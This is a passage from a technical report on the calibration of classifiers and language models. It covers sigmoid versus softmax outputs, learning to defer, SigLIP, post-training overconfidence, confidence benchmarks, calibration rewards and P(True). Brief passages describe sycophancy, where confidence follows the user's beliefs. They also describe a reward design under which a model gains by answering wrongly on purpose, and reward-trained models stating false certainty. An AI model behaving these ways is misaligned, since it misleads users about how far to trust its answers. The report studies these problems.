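The product score approaches 1 only if exactly one sigmoid does. The paper gives the probability of this as 1/2^K, but it should be K/2^K, or about 1% with ten classes, because any of the K classes could be the one. Both figures assume that logits are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, which isn't true of real logits. Still, in the paper's experiment, moving CIFAR-10 images far in random directions raised the highest sigmoid to nearly 1, while the product fell to a small value.

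Wójcik and colleagues corrected the product's underconfidence on ordinary images by fitting a weighted sum of the product's powers on validation data. They added about one random noise image, labelled as belonging to no class, for every ten validation images, much as Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures. They compared the method with eight others on clean and distorted CIFAR-10 images, using accuracy, ECE, log loss and the Brier score. Only ensembles ranked higher. The method did better than temperature scaling under strong distortion, but the difference in their average ranks over all conditions was not statistically significant.

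On images from outside the training classes, the product gave lower confidence than softmax in all twelve dataset combinations tested. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 with softmax to 0.64 with the product, and on ImageNet photographs from 0.86 to 0.18. A mean confidence of 0.64 is still high for images that contain none of the ten classes.

### Deciding when to defer to an expert

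Softmax is designed for cases where exactly one output is true. That suits a choice among classes, but it causes trouble when a network must also estimate whether a human expert would classify the case correctly, because the image can be a cat and the expert can also be right.

Mozannar and Sontag had proposed a softmax method for this problem in 2020. It adds a "defer" output to the K classes and trains with

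loss = −ln p_y − [expert is right] × ln p_defer

where the bracket is 1 if the expert classified the training example correctly and 0 otherwise. If the expert is right with probability q, the classes carry a total weight of 1 in this loss and "defer" carries a weight of q, so the best value of p_defer is q / (1 + q). For an expert who is right 75% of the time, it is 0.43. To recover q, one computes p_defer / (1 − p_defer). But nothing in softmax keeps p_defer below 0.5, and a value of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right with probability 1.5.

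In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other five. The softmax estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 for 39.4% of test images. After they capped these values at 1, the ECE of the estimate was 7.58%.

Their alternative gives every class a sigmoid and adds one more for whether the expert is right. That sigmoid has its own yes-or-no log loss and estimates q directly, so the estimate can't exceed 1. Its ECE was 3.01%. With an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, ECE was 1.68% for the sigmoid and 3.32% for softmax. When the training labels were random but the expert was still useful, the two ECEs were practically equal, at 2.05% and 2.07%.

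Verma and Nalisnick also tested the methods on about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The "expert" was another network that also saw information such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the distributions of predicted and actual error rates was 26.7 for softmax and 8.0 for sigmoids. The sigmoid systems were about as accurate as the softmax ones, or more accurate, on skin lesions, hate speech and galaxy images. None of these tests used a live human expert, and sigmoid training doesn't produce normalised probabilities across the classes.

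Temperature scaling is not a simple substitute here. Verma and Nalisnick know of no general procedure for recalibrating the softmax version, because its estimates can go above 1 and its outputs depend on one another. Isotonic regression needs only an ordering of the scores, so one could try fitting it to predict from the softmax estimate whether the expert was right, though they did not test this.

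### Models that match images with text

CLIP learned to match images with captions through a softmax, which compares each image with all the captions in a training batch. SigLIP, a later model, treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. Its logit for a pair is

z = scale × similarity + b

where the scale and the intercept b are both learned. The imbalance is again severe. A batch of 512 images and their captions contains 512 matching pairs and 261,632 mismatched ones, and a strongly negative b can keep the initial scores low.

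*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced SigLIP, compared sigmoid and softmax losses on accuracy rather than calibration. The models classified ImageNet photographs using only the names of the classes. After training on 3 billion examples in batches of 512, the sigmoid model was right on 51.5% of images and the softmax model on 47.7%. With batches of about 32,000, both reached 69.9%.

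People who use SigLIP as a classifier typically apply a softmax to the logits of the candidate classes, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains, instead of keeping the model's yes-or-no scores. The intercept b is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the classifier can no longer answer "none of these". Softmax can also make well-calibrated sigmoid logits overconfident. In the first row of the table of logits, it turned 0.60 into 0.74.

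*Language as a Label* (2025) found SigLIP worse calibrated on photographs of everyday postures than two models trained with softmax, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2. A single shared temperature brought the confidence of those two closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. The paper attributes this to the sigmoid loss, which doesn't make the classes compete. That is plausible, but the three models are separate releases that may differ in more than their loss, and the temperature was applied to the similarities alone, without the bias b. The test is therefore little evidence about SigLIP's original yes-or-no scores. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026), an audit of image-text models on the Metropolitan Museum's collection, leaves to future work whether SigLIP's loss improves calibration on rarer kinds of art.

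## How language model training changes calibration

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax, so it is an ordinary classifier with very many classes. But someone who asks it a question wants to know whether the whole answer is right, and there are at least three ways to get a probability for that.

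| What to calibrate | Where the number comes from | Example for "What is the capital of France?" |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | The softmax at one position | The token "Paris" has a probability of 0.4 |
| Meaning | The total probability of all wordings that mean the same | "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer versions add up to 0.7 |
| Stated confidence | Words or numbers that the model writes | "Paris. I am 90% sure." |

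When an answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the token's probability is also the answer's probability. A longer answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is spread over them, so a low probability for one sentence doesn't necessarily indicate doubt about the answer. Chatbot users see only the confidence a model states, not its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

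### What pretraining calibrates

Pretraining lowers a model's log loss on the next token across a huge body of text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it favours accurate probabilities. The image classifiers of 2017 lost this benefit because they could memorise their training sets. A language model trains on too much text to memorise, so pretrained models (base models) tend to have calibrated next-token probabilities.

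This calibration applies when the preceding text was written by people. A model that writes a long passage has to continue its own output, including any errors. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of −ln p over text that the model generates itself. The two should be equal, but entropy per token rose above log loss as the passages grew longer. On encyclopaedia articles and stories, this gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model a hundred times larger reduces it by only about a fifth. On computer code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size reduces the gap by about three quarters.

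### From tokens to meanings

Nothing in pretraining directly requires the probability of a meaning to be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured it as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question.
2. Reduce each one to a short answer, using another language model or a text-matching rule, and group the answers that mean the same.
3. Take the largest group as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence.
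4. Compare confidence with accuracy over many questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this confidence might be calibrated by extending the argument about proper losses from the section on deep classifiers. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model gives its leading answer a total probability of 70% across all wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording of that answer until they total 60% would lower the log loss by about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is calibrated on meanings, in the confidence sense, exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

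To make such an adjustment, the model must change the probability of its first token, before it has written anything. It needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". The estimate is easy to form for a question about capitals, but hard for a maths problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on meanings when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not those answers are right. The argument assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments.

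In more than 650 tests on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. The researchers also fine-tuned small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict the models' own answers to school maths questions. The better an add-on could predict these answers, the better calibrated its model was, as the theory predicts.

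### Why later training raises confidence

Developers follow pretraining with several kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss but applies it to examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning and preference training raise the probability of answers that earn a high reward, which changes which probabilities are best under the training objective.

Consider a class of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability r, log loss is lowest at r = 0.6. Under a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

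0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

which is highest at r = 1. The model learns to answer A every time. Its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples then both indicate 100% confidence, while its accuracy is 60%.

Preference training rewards a model for giving answers people prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the reward's effect on the model's probabilities but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(difference in reward / β). If the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and the difference in reward divided by β is 2 in A's favor, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to about 11, or 92%. The training objective doesn't tie that 92% to how often A is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that training on human feedback can also encourage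 sycophancy, in which a model's confidence follows the user's beliefs.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched much less well after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nakkiran and colleagues later compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One family of models isn't enough to confirm the theory, but calibration worsened where the theory predicts, when training switched away from a proper loss.

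Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 500 voice assistant requests, each belonging to one of 60 categories. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, where ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, and Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 0.396 to 0.329. The study measured confidence as the probability of the generated label, which also depends on the label's length. No model had more than 9 billion parameters. "Instruction-tuned" covers various mixtures of supervised and preference training, which may explain some of the disagreement between pairs.

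The good result for Qwen2.5-7B did not hold on harder questions. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on medical entrance exams, ECE was 32.4% for the post-trained version, 20.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and 50.4% for Gemma3-4B. A model's calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence about its calibration on another.

### How well recent models state their confidence

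Companies rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. The evidence on frontier models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who usually have to ask a model to state its confidence because they can't see its probabilities.

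ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote the 200 questions for the 15-model test mentioned in the first section. Each question has four options, and every model answered the full set three times. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Some of the results are below. The last column, computed here from the accuracies, is the Brier score that a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

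| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
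| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence between questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than it would have with the same confidence on every question, and Flash-Lite did worse than it would have that way. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high.

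Some of the gain over a constant must come from recognising the unknowable questions. On these, models tended to give a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing right at random, but they were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. The human comparison is based on one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

Question difficulty affects calibration at least as much as the choice of model. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve mostly older models to answer questions and state their confidence. On medical exam questions, the models were right 75 to 92% of the time, and ECE ranged from 2.6% to 14.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard, they were right 9 to 33% of the time, and ECE ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%. Habitually stating high confidence therefore causes little calibration error on the medical questions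 but a great deal on SimpleQA.

Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models in an easier condition and a harder one, in which the relevant evidence was buried. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%. In the harder condition, it stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers, and 81.4% of those 118 were right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

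### Grading that rewards guessing

A model can also convey uncertainty by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from saying "I don't know".

The first part of the argument links writing to a yes-or-no problem: is this statement valid? Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are random members of E. Then use the base model as a classifier that answers "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

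rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the log loss.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data and the model must name a date, it has no information and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These are all below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true birthday, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

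For arbitrary facts like these, the theory predicts that a base model's error rate should be at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model that makes no errors can't be calibrated. Their measure of calibration, δ, is based on how well the model's text matches the training text, not on whether its confidence in an answer is accurate. A model that says "I don't know" about obscure birthdays avoids errors by departing from the training distribution, but it can still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

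The way answers are graded can affect whether post-training produces such a model. If only right answers earn points and wrong answers lose none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth uses a rubric that may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

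*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that existing benchmarks adopt the penalty of t/(1 − t) points described in the first section and state the threshold t in the instructions. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) If the threshold is stated, a single well-calibrated model can score best at every setting. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

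Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, already runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. Its index of factual knowledge subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of the questions, so it must be wrong on about 22% and neither right nor wrong on the other 10%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Some of those wrong answers were reasonable to give, because under this penalty answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

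### Recalibrating with labels

The simplest way to correct stated confidence is to fit a recalibration function to it, as with any other score. Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to five models on SimpleQA, which reduced their ECEs from 61–89% to 2–6%.

Decisions based on those scores improved less than one would expect from the ECE. Wu and colleagues average the score under the marking scheme with penalty t/(1 − t) over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence s then earns s, a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), and a model that always abstains earns 0. For Llama-3.3-70B, recalibration raised this average from −2.97 to 0.02. The model was right on 19.4% of the questions, so stating a confidence of 0.194 for every answer would also have earned 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806 ≈ 0.02. Isotonic regression removed the false confidence, but the model's stated confidence barely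 separated right answers from wrong ones.

Changing the prompt improved Llama's score without any labels. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each and kept the most probable, the score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with accuracy largely unchanged. Having to divide the probability among several answers seems to keep the highest one lower. The new score is still below zero, which is worse than never answering.

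### Using the pretrained model as a reference

If post-training worsened a model's calibration, the pretrained version's probabilities may indicate how confident the model should be. A developer can run both versions on unlabelled questions and fit a temperature that brings the post-trained probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained ones. However, the two versions often choose different answers. When they do, the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's answer a low probability, even if that answer is better, and matching this probability makes the post-trained model underconfident.

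An earlier method, DACA, avoided this by using only the questions on which the two versions agree. This discards a lot of data, since the two versions disagreed on a median of 28.9% of medical questions and 46.7% of mathematics questions in the *SupportCal* study. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight. If the pretrained model assigns a probability of 0.40 to its own top answer and 0.30 to the post-trained model's answer, the ratio is 0.75. Multiplying this by the average ratio from other pretrained models, say 0.8, gives a weight of 0.6. Across twelve models on the medical questions, average ECE was 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. For Gemma3-4B, it was 50.4% without correction, 9.2% with DACA and 2.9% with SupportCal.

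Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared the layers of pre-trained models with those of their post-trained versions. When the two versions agreed on an answer, their intermediate layers also pointed to similar predictions, but the post-trained version was more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at one layer. Where the versions agree, the researchers' method matches the post-trained model's final probabilities to the pre-trained model's. Where they disagree, it matches how evenly the support for the answer is spread over the layers after the split. On a broad multiple-choice test, the method reduced ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Temperatures fitted with labels gave 1.5% and 2.3%, so labels would have brought almost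 no further improvement for Qwen2.5-14B.

These methods need the probabilities from both versions of the model, which companies with closed models seldom release. The experiments used multiple-choice questions. The methods fail on any task where the pretrained model is miscalibrated.

### Putting calibration into the reward

A developer who controls the training can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

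R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 | 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 |

With a reward for correctness alone, both rows would average 0.6, so training would not favor the honest figure. Under the reward that also scores confidence, the best confidence for an answer with probability p of being right is p, which earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

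Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score, although it is also proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty is bounded, so it can't outweigh the reward for being right.

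Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
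| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to score confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pretrained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated stated confidence. After training on correctness alone, the model stated near-certainty about almost everything, so its ECE equalled its error rate of 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. Its ECE on HotpotQA still improved, because accuracy rose towards its inflated confidence. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

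The Brier term corrected most of this miscalibration but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The reward improved calibration more than reasoning about uncertainty did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that reasoning. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model did equally well. ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still high, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

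A model with low calibration error can still give contradictory confidences to related questions, because calibration error is measured without comparing those confidences. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. The researchers instead trained a model with a penalty for any set of confidences that would guarantee a profit to a gambler betting against it. This made the model's confidences more coherent than fine-tuning on the Brier score did, including on kinds of question outside the training data.

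## Asking a language model whether an answer is correct

P(True) is the probability that a language model gives to "true" or "yes" when it judges whether a proposed answer is correct. Computing it requires one extra call to the model, which generates a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the score in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

### The procedure

1. Obtain an answer to the question.
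2. Show the question and answer to the model, and ask for a one-word verdict.
3. Read the probabilities of the two possible reply tokens.
4. Divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of both.
5. Ask again with the labels swapped, and average the two results.
6. Recalibrate the score on labelled answers from the same task.

The fourth step gives

score = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 on other openings such as "The" or "Well". Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives a normalised score of 0.75. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that normalising raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.78 when Gemma-3-4B judged its own answers to trivia questions, but made no difference for GLM-4-9B.

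The third step depends on how the model splits text into tokens. In Llama 2, "Yes" at the start of a word and "Yes" elsewhere are different tokens with different probabilities. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, warn that the choice of token can significantly affect the results. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had models pick an option by letter and added up the probabilities of all single-token variants of each letter. One can do the same for "yes" and "no".

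Swapping the option letters and averaging the results can correct for a model's preference for one letter regardless of its meaning. The prompts that Kadavath and colleagues printed always list "True" as option A and "False" as option B, so a model that favours the letter A would look too confident. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 when it is option A and 0.6 when it is option B. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. If the preference adds a constant to the log-odds of A, it raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. The preference therefore cancels in their average of 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. Platt scaling would also remove a constant preference through its intercept, so swapping matters most when there are no labelled examples to fit an intercept, or when the preference varies between questions.

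Some companies hide token probabilities but let users add a constant to a chosen token's logit. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* uses this to test whether a model's hidden score reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if a user subtracts 2.20 from the logit of "yes", the model still replies "yes" only if its score was at least 0.9. This assumes that the model always gives its most probable reply and uses only the two labels. To estimate the Brier score, the user draws a random threshold T between 0 and 1 for each answer and records 2T for every "yes" to a wrong answer, 2(1 − T) for every "no" to a right one, and 0 otherwise. The average is an unbiased estimate, though a noisier one than the actual scores would give. A related formula fits a temperature. On four open-weight models, with one query per calibration example, it achieved over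 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling.

Giovannotti and Gammerman compared temperature scaling with Venn–Abers calibration on Llama 2's answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages. With about 2,500 labelled examples, Venn–Abers had the lower expected calibration error for every choice of label tokens. They tested one small model, and the questions asked about the passages, not whether a proposed answer was correct.

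### Wordings and multiple right answers

The most obvious alternative to P(True) is the probability the model gave to the text of its answer. This probability is a product over tokens, so an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each gets only 0.36. It is also divided among the different ways to word the same answer, as in the "Paris" example in the previous section. P(True) is the probability of a single-token verdict, so neither the length of the answer nor the number of possible wordings lowers it.

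A correct answer can also get a low probability when a question has several right answers. There are eight primes below 20. A model that can list all eight and picks one at random gives each a probability of 0.125, and its repeated answers will mostly differ. But when asked whether 7 is a prime below 20, the model can give "true" a probability near 1.

Kadavath and colleagues measured how much a language model's answers varied, expecting them to vary more when the model didn't know the answer. On programming problems, this method worked less well as the models grew, because larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different correct programs.

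Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested the problem with 12,000 factual questions that have one, two, four or six right answers. Some of their results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, are:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | Mean P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 79.0 |
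| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 76.8 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 75.4 |

Agreement among samples fell as accuracy rose, while P(True) stayed fairly steady, as expected if the model's judgment of an answer doesn't depend on how many other answers are right. But P(True) was far too high throughout. On questions with one right answer, it averaged 79% when only 48% of the answers were right.

P(True) was also worse at ranking answers. On questions with one right answer, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for agreement and 0.81 for a length-adjusted probability of the answer text. On all four kinds of question together, the scores were 0.67, 0.75 and 0.74. The best method there scored 0.77 by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers. Several plausible answers then add to the score instead of lowering it, so the method can handle questions with multiple right answers without asking a yes-or-no question.

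Kapikiran and colleagues got results more favourable to P(True). With GPT-4.1, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the probability of the answer text did no better than guessing, at 0.48. But on medical exam questions, the log-probability of the text divided by its length had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for P(True). The comparison isn't quite fair, because P(True) scored a single answer, while the other methods scored the most probable of four samples. They call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is an ordinary AUROC and doesn't measure whether the scores match observed frequencies.

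### From lettered options to true or false

Kadavath and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions, where they labeled the options with letters and used the model's probability for each letter as its probability for that option. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of giving its letter.

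A model can answer a multiple-choice question just by comparing the options. To test whether it could also judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration also got worse because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples didn't help.

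("None of the above" can still be a useful warning sign. When Kapikiran and colleagues added it to a model's own candidate answers and treated its probability as a measure of doubt, AUROC rose in eleven of twelve comparisons. They never let the model choose that option as its answer.)

Next, Kadavath and colleagues took the right option and one random wrong option from each question, and asked the models whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This is the study's best evidence for asking directly whether an answer is true, but it doesn't show that two options are better than four, because the same models were already well calibrated with lettered options. In both formats, each possible answer is a single token, so the answer's wording doesn't matter.

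*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives a more direct comparison. The researchers tested six recent open-weight models on MMLU, scoring all four options of every question first by the probability of each letter and then by asking about each option separately. The table gives averages over the six models, computed for this report from the individual results.

| Confidence score | Pretrained models, ECE | Pretrained models, Brier | Chat models, ECE | Chat models, Brier |
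|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter | 0.062 | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.232 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.162 | 0.288 | 0.297 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.393 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.547 |

Asking about each option separately, or P(True), made calibration worse on average. It improved calibration for three of the pretrained models and worsened it for three. Among the chat models, it worsened calibration for five of the six.

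Part of this gap is arithmetic. The probabilities of the four letters add up to about one, so their average is close to 25%, which matches the share of options that are right, regardless of the model's accuracy. When the model judges each option separately, its confidences don't have to add up to one. In the chat models, the confidences for a question's four options added up to at least 135% on average, whichever way the researchers asked. Dividing each confidence by the total would remove this excess, but that works only when all the options can be listed.

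The chat models' Brier scores are poor in absolute terms too. Always answering 25% would score 0.188, which is better than the chat models' average with any of the three methods.

### When the model wrote the answer

Options written by exam setters may be easier to judge than a model's own mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had their models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, fill-in-the-blank, school mathematics and programming questions. Without examples from the task itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Most scores were close to 0.5, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong. Right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones.

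Twenty examples from the task gave reasonably good calibration but improved AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Together, the two changes improved the largest model's Brier score over the basic prompt on every task. Brier scores are harder to compare between models of different sizes, because small models got almost all the harder problems wrong, and a model that is almost always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by rejecting every answer.

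In practice, keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 may be enough. These were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Models of every size also judged the answers of smaller models more accurately, so having a large model check a smaller one may help.

More recent results are mixed. On questions with one right answer, Wang and colleagues found that showing Llama-3.1-70B its other candidate answers improved ranking but worsened overconfidence. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.76, and mean confidence rose from 79% to 88% while accuracy stayed at 48%. Kapikiran and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. GPT-4.1 was much more accurate than the far smaller Ministral-3-3B, but its P(True) had a lower AUROC on two of three datasets.

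Kadavath and colleagues also trained a yes-or-no output to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be correct. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the output to predict the fraction that were right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On fill-in-the-blank passages, the predictions were uniformly too low and had an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on these passages as well raised the AUROC on them to 0.85. A yes-or-no output can therefore lose its calibration when the task changes, even if it was trained with a proper loss.

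Finally, they tested a version of their models trained on human preferences. It was badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on all three evaluations they tried. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

### Scores that bunch near 0 and 1

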